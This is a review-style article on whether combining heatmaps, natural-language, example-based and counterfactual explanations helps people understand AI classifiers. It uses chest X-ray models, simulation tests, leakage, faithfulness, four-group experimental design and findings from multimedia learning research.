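# Combined AI explanations: do visuals, language, examples and counterfactuals together improve human understanding?

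## The four kinds of explanation and how understanding is tested

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to show people why an AI system produced a given output. Most current systems are neural networks, which compute an output from a very large number of learned numerical weights. People cannot find the reason for an output by inspecting the weights. Researchers therefore accompany the output with pictures, texts or cases, called explanations, that give the user some idea of how it came about.

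Four kinds of explanation recur in the literature. A heatmap, or saliency map, is a colour overlay that marks the parts of an input that most influenced the output. A natural language explanation gives reasons in a sentence or short text. An example-based explanation presents similar or typical cases, along with their labels or the system's outputs for them. A counterfactual explanation is a minimally changed input that would have received a different output.

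A combined explanation presents two or more of these kinds for the same output, together or one after the other. As early as 2018, a system that answered questions about images marked its evidence in the picture and gave a reason in words. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) explicitly treated the different forms of explanation as building blocks. They identified twelve forms that people without technical training can follow, including feature attributions (scores for how much each input feature pushed the output up or down), decision rules, and similar, typical and counterfactual examples. They then had 32 laypeople select and sort cards showing these forms for tasks in health, safety, finance and education. Such exercises show which explanations people want, but not whether people understand a system better with several explanations than with the best one alone. There is some reason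 to doubt that they do, because each added part raises the cognitive load, the demand a task places on limited working memory.

### One X-ray, four explanations

For example, a classifier f might receive a chest X-ray x and report pneumonia. Pneumonia shows up on an X-ray mainly as opacity, a hazy area in the lung.

Grad-CAM is a common way to make a heatmap for such a classifier. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the network's feature maps, which are small grids of numbers that each respond to some visual pattern. The method computes how much the pneumonia score would change if a cell in the last layer of these maps changed slightly, and averages the result over all cells of map Aₖ to get a weight αₖ for that map. It then adds up the maps according to their weights and sets every negative value to zero:

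heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the picture shows only the regions that raise the pneumonia score and leaves out evidence against pneumonia. For the networks of that period, the result was a coarse 14 by 14 grid, which software stretched to cover the image.

A heatmap shows where the evidence lies, but not what about that place mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this with a photograph of a cat. The map locates the cat easily, but a viewer cannot tell from it why the network chose the label "tiger cat". The gap is wider in radiology. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) point out in *GANterfactual* that opacity is a matter of texture, which information about location cannot convey well. A red patch over the lower right lung could mean that the classifier is responding to haze or to a piece of medical tubing lying across the same spot.

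An explanation can name the finding in a sentence, such as "Hazy opacity at the right lung base, most consistent with pneumonia." Developers generate these sentences by attaching a text decoder, a language model that writes one word at a time, to the classifier. *WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) describes the usual setup. For each predicted diagnosis, the decoder receives the name of the diagnosis, the image features and the full list of predictions. It learns to write from radiologists' sentences. The main source of these is a collection of over 38,000 explanations from radiology reports, presented in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language* (Kayser, Emde and colleagues, 2022).

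The sentence describes the kind of finding that supports the diagnosis in clinicians' own terms, but it is vague about the finding's position and extent. It also doesn't guarantee that the classifier used that finding, a problem discussed below under faithfulness.

The third format answers a different question: what does this case resemble? The simplest method is a nearest-neighbour search, which retrieves the past cases closest to the new one. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, stress that everything depends on where one measures closeness. Distance between raw pixels describes the images and has little to do with the model. To bring the model in, one can compare the activity of its last hidden layer, h₋₁, for the two images:

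d(x, x') = ‖h₋₁(x) − h₋₁(x')‖

Two X-rays are then close if the network represents them alike, even if they look different to the eye.

Another approach uses prototypes. *ProtoPNet*, as described in the chest X-ray paper *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), learns a small set of typical visual patterns during training. It compares each of these prototypes with every location in a new image, keeps the best match for each, and computes its output as a weighted sum of these matches. The comparison with typical cases is therefore part of computing the output, whereas a nearest-neighbour search usually comes afterwards.

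When an explanation shows similar cases, the user has to work out what makes them similar. Poché and his co-authors give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where a person may think the colour matters while the model responds to the shape. The search can also return cases that don't share the patient's disease. In *CheXtriev*, Akash, Tadanki and Sivaswamy (2026) built a search system for chest X-rays that compares eighteen anatomical regions, and it beat three other methods on average. Among the five closest cases to an X-ray with pneumonia, 27.1 percent also had pneumonia, which is an average of between one and two cases out of five. For lung opacity the figure was 87.6 percent.

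Finally, a counterfactual explanation can be an edited X-ray that shows the same chest without the haze, which the classifier no longer labels as pneumonia. The method searches for the input x' closest to the original x for which the classifier's output changes, so that f(x') ≠ f(x). If the search covers only real images from the training data, the result is the nearest one that the classifier labelled differently. Most work on medical images generates a new image instead.

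Generation is harder than the definition suggests. If a program adjusts single pixels until the output flips, it usually finds changes that nobody can see, which is how an adversarial attack on a classifier works. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, avoid this with an autoencoder, a network whose encoder E compresses an image into a short code z and whose decoder D rebuilds the image from the code. They move the code in the direction that changes the classifier's prediction and then decode it:

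z_λ = z + λ · ∂f(D(z))/∂z,  x'_λ = D(z_λ)

Because the decoder has learned to generate chest X-rays, the altered image still looks like one. Varying λ gives a short animation in which the abnormality fades or grows. The authors choose the range of λ so that the prediction falls by 30 percent at one end. An animation may therefore stop before the output flips, in which case it is not strictly a counterfactual.

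Mertes and colleagues instead train a pair of networks to translate X-rays showing pneumonia into healthy ones and back, and they add the classifier's decision to the training objective. Without this, the edited image would show how the two groups of patients differ in the data, regardless of what the classifier had learned.

A counterfactual shows how the image would have to differ for the output to change. It presents only one such change, though several may exist, and the viewer has to spot it. Cohen and his co-authors concede that if the decoder cannot draw a feature the classifier uses, the animation cannot show it.

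### Putting the parts together

The main argument for combining the four formats is that each leaves out different information. A sentence can name a finding that a heatmap only locates, but it is less precise about where the finding is. Similar cases need something to show what the similarity is based on. Akash and colleagues do this by covering one anatomical region of a retrieved X-ray at a time and measuring how far its similarity to the new case drops, which produces a heatmap of the regions that make the two images similar. In their example, the new case and the first three retrieved cases all show an enlarged heart, and the heatmap centres on the heart. The fourth retrieved case is a wrong match, and the heatmap reveals the error by spreading over the lungs instead.

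Formats can also complement each other by helping in different situations. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021), a study of a classifier for collapsed lungs, cites its authors' preliminary work, which used ordinary photographs and lay participants. Examples helped participants recognise when the AI was right, while heatmaps helped them notice its errors. The study combined the two for that reason, although the finding came from outside medicine.

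The parts of a combined explanation may also repeat one another. If the heatmap covers the right lung base and the sentence reads "the model relied on the right lung base", the user gets the same fact twice. Repetition can help someone who misread the heatmap, but everyone else spends extra time reading it.

The parts of a combined explanation can contradict each other. For example, the heatmap may mark the heart while the sentence describes haze in the right lung, or four of the five similar cases may have no pneumonia label. The conflict may be a useful warning that something is wrong with the classifier, but it may just as well come from one of the explanation methods, since separate programs produced the parts. The user usually cannot tell which. Because rating each part separately is not enough, *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of AI advice on chest X-rays, also collected a rating of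 how correctly the heatmap and text, as a joint explanation, accounted for the advice.

Combined explanations differ from explanations of models that take several kinds of input, though writers call both "multimodal". *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) discusses a system that reads a chest X-ray along with the patient's clinical notes and reports pneumonia. A standard analysis would give a heatmap over the lungs and a highlight on the word "cough". Both are feature attributions, so this is one kind of explanation applied to two inputs. Agarwal objects that the pair cannot show how the inputs worked together. The model may have used both, or it may have ignored the X-ray and relied on a word that often accompanies pneumonia in the training data. A combined explanation in the sense used here can concern a model with only one input, such as the X-ray classifier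 f.

### What counts as understanding

Researchers cannot observe understanding directly, so each study defines it through some task. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and sorted their measures into understanding, trust, usability and the joint performance of people and AI. It divided measures of understanding into objective ones, which have right and wrong answers, and subjective ones. The distinction matters because explanations in these studies raised people's own sense of understanding but had mixed results on objective tests.

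In forward simulation, people predict the system's output on new inputs. For example, a participant sees an unfamiliar X-ray and predicts whether f will report pneumonia. The correct answer is whatever f reports, even when f is wrong. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed both this task and counterfactual simulation. In their version of counterfactual simulation, participants had to work out what to change in an input to get a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed the task so that they could collect and score many answers. Their participants saw an input with its output and then predicted the output for an edited version. With the X-ray, participants would predict whether f still reports pneumonia after someone has removed the haze from the right lung base.

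A simulation test is easy to get wrong, and Hase and Bansal set four rules for it:

- The cases that come with explanations must differ from the cases in the test; otherwise the explanation may simply contain the answer.
- The comparison group must see the same example cases without explanations, because examples alone already teach people something about a model.
- The test must contain as many cases where the model is wrong as cases where it is right. A participant who knows medicine and ignores the model would otherwise score well.
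- Participants must answer every item, so that an explanation which helps in a few special cases cannot look better than it is.

In the forward test, participants first studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted again. The improvement between the two rounds of predictions measures the effect of the explanations.

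The fourth rule is open to dispute. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which studies language models' explanations of their own answers, uses the opposite rule. Annotators judge whether an explanation logically implies an answer to the edited question. If it implies none, the item is excluded, and precision is the share of the remaining items on which the annotators' prediction matches the model's actual output. This isolates misleading explanations, but it also overrates explanations that apply to very few cases, so the paper also measures generality, the range of cases an explanation covers. Scores from the two procedures are not comparable.

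Comprehension questions ask about the system without asking for a prediction, for instance which of two features has more influence on its output. They are quick and have correct answers, but someone who remembers a heatmap can answer them without being able to predict what the classifier would do with a new patient.

Tests in which people make decisions with AI advice come closer to real use. A radiologist sees the output of f with its explanation and makes the final diagnosis, which the researchers score against the patient's true condition. Good performance is valuable, but it is an indirect sign of understanding, because a radiologist can reach the right diagnosis from the X-ray alone and a novice can do well by accepting everything an accurate AI suggests. Understanding should show most clearly when the AI is wrong. The danger in those cases is over-reliance, which means accepting the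 AI's incorrect advice.

Self-rating is the easiest measure to collect. Participants rate how well they understand the system or how satisfied they are with the explanation, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. The ratings record a feeling of understanding, which has some importance because people may not use a system that baffles them. However, a participant can give the top rating and still fail the simulation test.

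Language models now sometimes replace human participants in simulation tests. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict the answers of three smaller language models, with and without an explanation. Such a test is cheap to run at scale and measures how much usable information an explanation holds. A language model does not get tired or skip text, so its score is weak evidence of what a busy person would take in.

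### Leakage, faithfulness and plausibility

Leakage occurs when an explanation reveals the answer to the test of understanding. For example, the sentence "Hazy opacity, most consistent with pneumonia" includes the classifier's output, so anyone who reads it can predict the output for that X-ray without knowing anything about the classifier. Similar cases also leak the answer if most of them are labeled "pneumonia". A heatmap leaks less, unless its caption names the class it explains.

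Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, measured how often written explanations give away the output, a problem called leakage. They tested whether a language model could guess the output from the explanation alone, using two collections of explanations that people had written for language tasks. It succeeded for about 85 percent of the explanations in one collection and about 97 percent in the other. They do not regard leakage as a fault in an explanation, because a good reason often implies its conclusion, but a test should not give credit for it.

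Their remedy is to split the cases into two groups, those in which the explanation leaks and those in which it does not. Within each group they compute how much more often an observer predicts the output correctly with input and explanation than with the input alone. The final score is the plain average of the two results:

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

LAS₀ stands for the group without leakage and LAS₁ for the group with it. The equal weights prevent the larger group from dominating, but they make the score unstable when one group is small. If 97 percent of 1,000 explanations leak, the remaining 30 determine half of the score. Hase and Bansal's first rule, to use separate cases for explanation and test, avoids this problem when a study permits it.

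Leakage is a particular risk in research on combined explanations. For example, a group shown heatmaps might predict the classifier's output correctly in 65 percent of cases, and a group shown heatmaps and sentences in 90 percent. If the sentences accompany the test cases themselves, the 25-point difference may come entirely from participants reading the answer in them.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the system computed. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Text is the kind of explanation that can most easily be plausible without being faithful. Rio-Torto and colleagues argue that a decoder trained on radiologists' sentences learns to write what a radiologist would have written about the image. Such a sentence may happen to describe the classifier's reasoning accurately when the classifier is right for the usual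 medical reasons, but the decoder still writes like a radiologist when the classifier is wrong and its reasoning has departed from the radiologist's. The common practice of scoring generated explanations by their similarity to human ones has the same weakness. Hase and colleagues observe that if the true label is A and the model predicts B, that kind of score rewards an explanation that supports A.

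*WeNLEX* tries to tie the sentence back to the classifier. During training, a second network turns each sentence into an image, which the classifier then processes. The system learns to write sentences whose images produce internal features and a diagnosis that match those for the original X-ray. Sentences from clinicians, as few as five per diagnosis, keep the language natural. This method links the sentence to the classifier more strongly than imitating human text does, but the link depends on how well the image generator renders the sentence.

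Heatmaps can fail in the same way while looking more objective. One check is to reset the classifier's layers to random values, one after another, and see whether the heatmap changes. If it stays the same, it cannot explain what the classifier computed. Cohen and colleagues ran this check on chest X-rays. Heatmaps from an older method, guided backpropagation, stayed very similar even after they had reset a large part of the network. Heatmaps from their own method changed fastest.

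A combined explanation can seem more plausible than its parts. A heatmap over the lung and a sentence about haze in the lung seem to confirm each other. But if the decoder learned the sentence from radiologists, the agreement shows only that radiologists would also mention the marked region. The user may become more confident without understanding the classifier any better. A simulation test can detect this, because a person with a convincing but false picture of f will predict its outputs badly, especially in cases where f departs from medical practice.

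### A fair test with four groups

An experiment that tests whether two explanations are better than one needs four groups, with participants assigned at random. One group receives no explanation, one receives explanation A, one receives explanation B, and one receives both. All four groups take the same test. In the following invented example, A is a heatmap, B is a sentence, and the numbers are accuracies in a forward simulation test.

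| | No sentence | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 60% | 66% |
| Heatmap | 64% | 68% |

The combination gain is the score with the combined explanation minus the score with its best single part. The sentence is the better part here, so the gain is 68 − 66 = +2 points. The interaction effect is the effect of the two formats together minus the sum of their separate effects. The heatmap alone adds 4 points and the sentence alone adds 6, so the combined group would reach 70 percent if the effects added up. It reaches 68, so the interaction effect is 68 − 64 − 66 + 60 = −2 points.

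The combination gain can be positive while the interaction effect is negative. The combination gain is the relevant measure for a developer who already offers the sentence and is deciding whether to add the heatmap, and here it is small but positive. A claim that the formats reinforce each other requires a positive interaction effect, but here the effect is negative because the formats provide some of the same help. A test that is too easy can also produce a negative interaction, because two formats that each bring people to 95 percent leave almost no room for improvement when combined.

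Dropping a group can lead to a wrong conclusion. A study with only the first and last groups would correctly report that the combined explanation raises accuracy by 8 points, but would not show that the sentence alone accounts for 6 of them. A study that compared the combined explanation with the heatmap alone would report a gain of 4 points, twice the correct figure, because the heatmap is the weaker part. When researchers pick the better single format after seeing the results, they tend to pick one that scored well partly by luck, which makes the combination gain slightly too low.

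Hong and Roth report figures that can be used to calculate both quantities. They had three language models answer questions about short passages. Each explanation consisted of the sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer, the most influential word, or the sentence together with its most influential word. GPT-5-mini then predicted the model's answer to another question on the same passage. The first three columns of numbers show the change in correct predictions, in percentage points, compared with no explanation. The last two columns are differences between those changes.

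| Model explained | Sentence | Word | Both | Combination gain | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +16.9 | −0.3 | +8.9 | −8.1 | −7.7 |
| Mistral-7B | +9.9 | −1.1 | +8.1 | −1.8 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.7 | +0.6 | +8.8 | −5.9 | −6.4 |

Adding the word made the explanation worse for all three models. A study with no single-part groups would have missed this and reported an improvement of 8 to 9 points. The experiment is limited evidence on whether combined explanations improve human understanding, because the predictor was a language model and the models explained date from 2024. Both parts were also feature attributions in written form, so the experiment did not combine any two of the four formats.

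Sample size is a further obstacle for human studies. Suppose each group in the heatmap example has n people, whose individual accuracies have a standard deviation of 12 points. The main effect of the heatmap is 3 points, the average of its effect without the sentence (4 points) and with it (2 points). Averaging cancels some of the random error, so the standard error of the main effect is 12/√n. The interaction effect is the difference between the same two effects. Taking the difference does not cancel any random error, so the standard error is 24/√n, twice as large.

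Because error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting a main effect of the same size. Interactions are often smaller than main effects, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many people. In the example, an 80 percent chance of detecting the heatmap's main effect at the usual 5 percent threshold requires about 126 people per group. The same chance of detecting the combination gain requires about 565 per group, and detecting the interaction requires about 1,130 per group, or more than 4,500 people in total.

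Few experiments with people come near such numbers. Hase and Bansal collected over 2,100 responses, but these came from only 32 students, spread over five explanation methods and two kinds of data. For their combined explanation of a text classifier, the estimated change in accuracy was 3.8 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. A study like this could not detect a true gain or loss of 2 points. A finding of "no significant interaction" in a small study therefore usually does not show that the formats work independently.

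Even a large study with all four groups leaves open whether combining formats itself helps, because a heatmap with a sentence normally carries more information than either part. If the combined group does better, the cause may be the second format or the additional information, which a longer sentence could have delivered just as well. In Hong and Roth's study, more information helped without a change of format. The average improvement rose from 13.8 to 16.9 points when they named the three most influential sentences instead of one.

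Researchers can credit the format for an improvement only if they hold the information constant. They could compare a heatmap plus a short sentence with one longer sentence that also describes the marked region, and give both groups the same time. Matching the content is difficult because no sentence reproduces the exact outline of a patch of colour. Hong and Roth attempted something similar by having a language model rewrite the influential sentence as more fluent text. The improvement fell to about 2 points. However, the model had to produce a single concise sentence and may have dropped some of the evidence, so the two versions may again have differed in content.

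## What research on learning predicts about combined formats

Educational psychologists had compared explanations in words, pictures and examples for decades before researchers tried to explain neural networks. In a typical experiment, students study a short lesson in one of several formats and then take a test. Some of the resulting theories predict that adding a second format helps learning, while others predict that it interferes.

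### Why a second format should help

In his dual coding theory, the psychologist Allan Paivio proposed that people process words and images in two separate mental systems. Someone who hears the word "piston" while looking at a piston forms a verbal and a visual representation and can connect the two, so either can later call up the other.

In *Multimedia Learning*, the educational psychologist Richard Mayer (1997) built on this idea to explain how people learn how a mechanism such as a bicycle pump works. The learner selects the relevant words and images and organises each set into a chain of causes and effects (the handle goes up, the piston rises, the inlet valve opens). The learner then matches the two chains link by link, which requires holding both versions of a link in short-term memory at once. Mayer therefore expects people to understand an explanation better from words and pictures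 than from words alone, a claim known as the multimedia principle. He also expects this advantage to depend on presenting matching words and pictures together.

In the classic experiment, reported in *Animations Need Narrations* (1991), Mayer and Anderson used a 30-second animation with narration, played three times, to teach students who knew little about mechanics how a pump works. The test asked about things the lesson had not covered, such as what could be wrong if someone works the handle and no air comes out. A hole in the cylinder or a stuck valve were acceptable answers. Students who received words with pictures did better than students who saw only the animation, heard only the narration or had no lesson. In the Chartered College of Teaching's *How multimedia can improve learning and instruction*, Mayer writes that adding the animation to the narration led to "more than twice as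 many useful answers".

Childress's *Effects of Animation and Narration on Recall and Problem-Solving Performance* describes how Mayer and Anderson repeated the experiment in 1992 with more groups. Some students received both formats at the same time. Others received them one after the other, in one of three orders, and further groups received a single format or no lesson. Only the simultaneous group did better on problem-solving. The other groups, including those with a single format and those with no lesson, did not differ significantly from one another.

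This pattern suggests a positive interaction effect, since the two formats helped little separately but a lot together. Additional content cannot explain the difference, because the students who received the formats in succession had the same words and pictures as those who received them simultaneously.

Childress could not reproduce the advantage of simultaneous presentation. He reused the pump tests, added a lesson on how brass instruments make sound, and compared presenting the two formats together with presenting them one after the other, in both orders. Neither problem-solving nor recall differed significantly. The sound sometimes skipped during his presentations, which may have made the results less clear. All his participants received both formats, so his study casts doubt on the importance of timing but does not test the multimedia principle itself.

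In *The multiple representations principle in multimedia learning*, Shaaron Ainsworth distinguishes three ways representations can support each other. They can complement each other by carrying different information or suiting different tasks. A familiar representation can constrain how people interpret an unfamiliar one. Learners can also build deeper understanding by working out what several representations have in common. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the second way with a text that gives a temperature without a scale, where nearby representations keep readers from assuming Fahrenheit. For the third, it suggests explaining how a quadratic equation describes the area of a square in a picture.

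All three functions could apply to the chest X-ray classifier f. A sentence complements the heatmap by naming a texture. It constrains how a user reads the heatmap if it rules out the medical tubing under the same red patch. A user who compares several heatmaps and similar cases might also construct a general idea of what f responds to. But Ainsworth, in *DeFT*, cautions that many studies failed to find the expected benefits of multiple representations. She attributes success to a combination of design, function and the mental tasks learners must perform, including relating the representations to each other.

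### Why it may do harm

The educational psychologist John Sweller based his cognitive load theory on the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few items at a time. According to the theory, anything a lesson makes people do besides learning uses up some of this capacity.

One such activity is searching. When a text and a diagram make sense only together but are separated on the page, the reader must keep a phrase in mind while searching the diagram for the part it refers to. This is the split-attention effect, and designers can reduce it by writing the words into the diagram.

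The redundancy effect occurs when readers can understand a diagram on its own but still read the accompanying text and check whether it adds anything. Deleting the text helps in this case, but moving it into the diagram does not, because that makes the text harder to ignore. A designer therefore has to know whether users can understand each part by itself before choosing a layout.

Mayer, Heiser and Lonn (2001), in *Cognitive Constraints on Multimedia Learning*, tested a narrower form of redundancy, in which the same words appear as speech and as print. They showed a 140-second narrated animation about how lightning forms to 109 students who knew little about weather. One group saw only the narrated animation, a second also saw a summary of each spoken passage at the bottom of the screen, and a third also saw the full transcript. All the students then wrote down how lightning works, which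 tested retention, and answered four transfer questions, such as how to reduce the intensity of lightning.

| Text on screen | Students | Retention (out of 8) | Acceptable transfer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 5.22 | 4.64 |
| Summary | 37 | 4.51 | 2.78 |
| Full transcript | 36 | 3.92 | 2.75 |

Students who saw the transcript gave 41 percent fewer acceptable answers on the transfer test, although it contained only the words they were hearing. The summary reduced acceptable answers by about as much. This suggests that the text drew students' eyes away from the animation, because the summary would have done more harm than the transcript if the main difficulty had been reconciling a shortened text with the full narration.

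The result contradicts what Mayer and colleagues call the information delivery hypothesis, the view that each additional way of presenting the same content gives people another chance to take it in. A developer who adds a sentence that only repeats the location shown by the heatmap makes the same assumption. However, the result may not fully apply to that case, because Mayer and colleagues expect harm only when material goes by quickly and the learner cannot control the pace. A heatmap and a sentence usually stay on the screen until the user moves on.

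Interesting but irrelevant additions also harmed learning, and their position mattered. In another of the lightning experiments, two groups of 16 students watched the same animation and short video clips about lightning storms. The clips did not help to explain how lightning forms. Students who saw the clips after the animation gave an average of 4.38 acceptable transfer answers, compared with 2.94 for those who saw them first. Mayer and colleagues suggest that the clips brought the wrong background knowledge to mind, and students then tried to fit the explanation into it.

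The last two effects depend on what a person already knows. A worked example is a solved problem that shows the steps to the answer. Beginners often learn more from studying worked examples than from attempting the problems themselves, because searching for a solution takes up the memory they need to learn the method. More advanced learners already know the steps, so the same help becomes redundant and can even slow them down, which is called the expertise-reversal effect. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* reviews cases in which experienced technical trainees learned less than expected from instruction. It also reports that, in medicine, less experienced students sometimes recalled specific cases better than experienced practitioners.

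A meta-analysis of the effect by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod gathered 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers from Learning & the Brain. Mayer also found that the advantage of words with pictures was largest for students who knew little about the subject and had strong spatial ability.

### How large the effects are

Researchers usually express such differences as effect sizes, measured in standard deviations of the test scores. With an effect size of 0.5, the average person in the better group scores higher than about 69 percent of the other group.

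The early figures were far larger than that. Mayer and Moreno (2002), in *Aids to computer-based multimedia learning*, summarise tests from their own laboratory. They report a median effect size of 1.90 for adding animation to narration (three tests) and 1.24 for leaving out redundant on-screen text (two tests). Participant selection probably raised the first figure, because Mayer's 1997 review counted, where the data allowed, only students with little prior knowledge and strong spatial ability, who benefit most.

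Later syntheses report smaller effects. Hendrick's *Which Multimedia Strategies Actually Improve Learning?* discusses a new meta-analysis of Mayer's own research that found a moderate average effect of 0.37 across 591 effects from 181 studies. That average covers all of Mayer's design principles, so it doesn't directly correct the 1.90, but it is a better guide to how much a well-designed lesson gains from following one of them.

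*Multimedia Design for Learning* (Noetel, Griffith and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest overview and does not depend on one laboratory. It combined 29 reviews covering 1,189 studies and 78,177 participants, and found reliable learning benefits for eleven design principles. Some of the largest benefits came from placing related words and pictures close together in space or time, and from signalling (using cues such as highlights to direct attention to what matters). Childress's failure to find a benefit from simultaneous presentation therefore looks like an exception.

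Examples have effects of a similar size. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (2023) found an effect of 0.48 for worked examples, although Learning & the Brain points out that not all the studies agreed. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) found an average effect of 0.50 for comparing cases, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.56.

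| Comparison | Basis | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Narration with animation, against narration alone | 3 tests, one laboratory | 1.90 |
| Narrated animation without on-screen text, against the same with text | 2 tests, one laboratory | 1.24 |
| All of Mayer's design principles | 591 effects | 0.37 |
| Worked examples in mathematics | Meta-analysis | 0.48 |
| Comparing cases | Meta-analysis | 0.50 |

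None of these figures is a combination gain. The 1.90, for instance, compares the combined format with words alone, so it equals the combination gain only if words alone were at least as good as pictures alone. The later averages are still useful for planning. By the method used for the heatmap example above, a study comparing two groups needs about 115 people in each for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.37.

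### Predictions for AI explanations

These theories say nothing about AI, but one can derive predictions from them that an experiment could check.

Words should help when they name what a highlighted region shows, as "hazy opacity" does. People should then do better on a forward simulation test with new X-rays when given the combined explanation than when given the heatmap or the sentence alone. The gain should be larger if the phrase is next to the red patch, with a line connecting them, than if it is in a paragraph elsewhere on the screen. The theories predict no gain from a sentence that only gives the patch's position.

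Such a repetitive sentence should mainly slow the user down. A user with no time limit should predict f's output about as well as before. Twenty words take roughly five seconds to read, which adds up to about eight minutes over a hundred X-rays. Under a time limit, accuracy should fall too, because reading the sentence leaves less time for the image. An experimenter who measures only accuracy and sets no time limit could therefore miss the effect of redundancy altogether. Spoken words may compete less with the image. In all four tests that Mayer and Moreno report, students learned more from an animation with narration than from the same animation with printed words.

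Paired cases should help when they differ in one relevant feature. *The Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction* (Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin, 2017) argues that comparison helps people recognise which features are important. If a counterfactual removes only the haze, the user can attribute the changed output to the haze. If it also removes the tubing, either change could be responsible. A real X-ray retrieved from the training data will usually differ from the original in many ways, such as the patient's build and position, so users should learn less about f from it than from a good edit.

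Alfieri and colleagues found that learners gained more when they received the general principle after comparing the cases, which suggests showing the pair of X-rays first and the sentence second. Comparison also worked better with perceptual content, which favours images. However, learners gained more when they were asked to find similarities, whereas a counterfactual requires people to spot a difference. The average of 0.50 therefore supports sets of similar cases at least as much as it supports counterfactuals. The benefit was also larger on immediate tests, so a study that tests people minutes after the explanation may overstate what they will remember.

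Novices and experts should need different amounts of explanation. A layperson may not know what opacity looks like and could use the heatmap, the phrase and a typical case together. A radiologist sees the haze at once and might do better with less. This prediction is uncertain, though, because a radiologist who is an expert on lungs may know nothing about f. Such a radiologist doesn't need a sentence describing pneumonia but could still learn from one saying that f often mistakes tubing for haze. Two studies discussed later, a quiz experiment with experts and novices and an eye-tracking study of dermatologists, are relevant to how much explanation such users can take in.

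### How far the analogy holds

The words and animation in a lesson on pumps describe the same mechanism, and the author knows how it works, so a student who connects them ends up with a true picture. An AI explanation may be unfaithful to the model, and the user generally has no way to find out. The evidence that signalling helps learners depends on the highlights marking the right things. A teacher who highlights part of a diagram knows that it matters, but a heatmap comes from a program whose method may be flawed.

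The mental processes that make good combinations effective could make bad ones harmful. Suppose f responds to medical tubing, and the heatmap marks an area with both tubing and haze. A decoder trained on radiologists' sentences generates "hazy opacity at the right lung base". Users who see only the heatmap may remain undecided between haze and tubing. Users who see both connect the sentence to the heatmap, as Mayer describes, and settle on haze. On new X-rays that show tubing but no haze, f reports pneumonia, but the users who saw both predict that it will not. If the undecided users guess, the heatmap group will be right about half the time on these images and the combined group almost never. In Ainsworth's terms, the sentence constrained how users interpreted the heatmap, but it led them to the wrong interpretation.

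The same user would predict f correctly on ordinary pneumonia cases with both haze and tubing. The measured gain from combining formats would then depend on how many unusual X-rays the test contains, a problem that doesn't arise with pumps. Knowledge of physics also helps people answer the lightning questions, whereas medical knowledge can lead them to a wrong answer in a simulation test.

Research on flawed teaching material is somewhat more relevant. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) combines 177 effect sizes from 42 papers in which learners studied examples containing errors. But the designers of such examples have to know where the errors are, while often nobody knows where an unfaithful explanation is wrong.

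The subject matter also differs. The pump lesson covers the whole mechanism, which has a few moving parts and works the same way on every stroke. A heatmap or a counterfactual covers a single output, and the user has to guess how far it applies to the next patient. Worked examples in algebra help because the same method solves the next problem. The similar cases in an example-based explanation show only labels or outputs, without the steps that led to them, and the network may respond to different features in different images. If a developer retrains the classifier, what the user has learned about it may also be out of date.

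Finally, students take their tests after the lesson, while a radiologist normally has the explanation on the screen when making a decision. Having it there may reduce the effects of limited memory. It also means the radiologist can use an explanation well for one patient without remembering anything about the classifier afterwards.

Learning research therefore cannot show that a combined explanation improves understanding of an AI system, or that a gain of 0.4 or 0.5 would carry over to such a system. It does give reasons to test some combinations first, such as a heatmap with a phrase that names the finding. Experiments with actual classifiers are needed to find out whether these combinations help people predict what a classifier will do, particularly when it is wrong.

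## Experiments in which people predict what a classifier will do

A few experiments have given people several explanations of an AI system and then asked them to predict what it would do. Most of the systems date from 2018 to 2023 and are small by current standards, so the results describe how people used explanations of models from that period.

### Spotting a system's mistakes

In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) built a system that answers a question about a photograph, marks the evidence in the picture and gives a reason in words. When asked whether a plate of food is a healthy meal, it answers "no", highlights the hot dog and mentions the hot dog and toppings in its written reason. Another version names the activity in a photograph, choosing from 397 activities such as mowing a lawn or mountain biking.

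The system computes its answer first. A separate explanation module then takes the image, the question and the answer, divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid, and gives each cell a weight α. The weights add up to 1, and the heatmap displays them. The module also uses them to average the image features f of all the cells:

v = Σ αₙₘ fₙₘ

It passes v to a text decoder along with the question and the answer. The sentence therefore depends on the region the heatmap marks, so the two are more closely linked than if separate programs had produced them.

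This link does not make either part faithful. The explanation module learned from reasons that people had written, while the step that computes the answer has its own map of weights. Park and colleagues compared this map and the explanation module's map with the areas that people had marked as evidence. For activities, the rank correlation with the human markings was 0.39 for the explanation map and 0.01 for the answering step's map. The explanation map is more plausible, but it differs from the map behind the answer.

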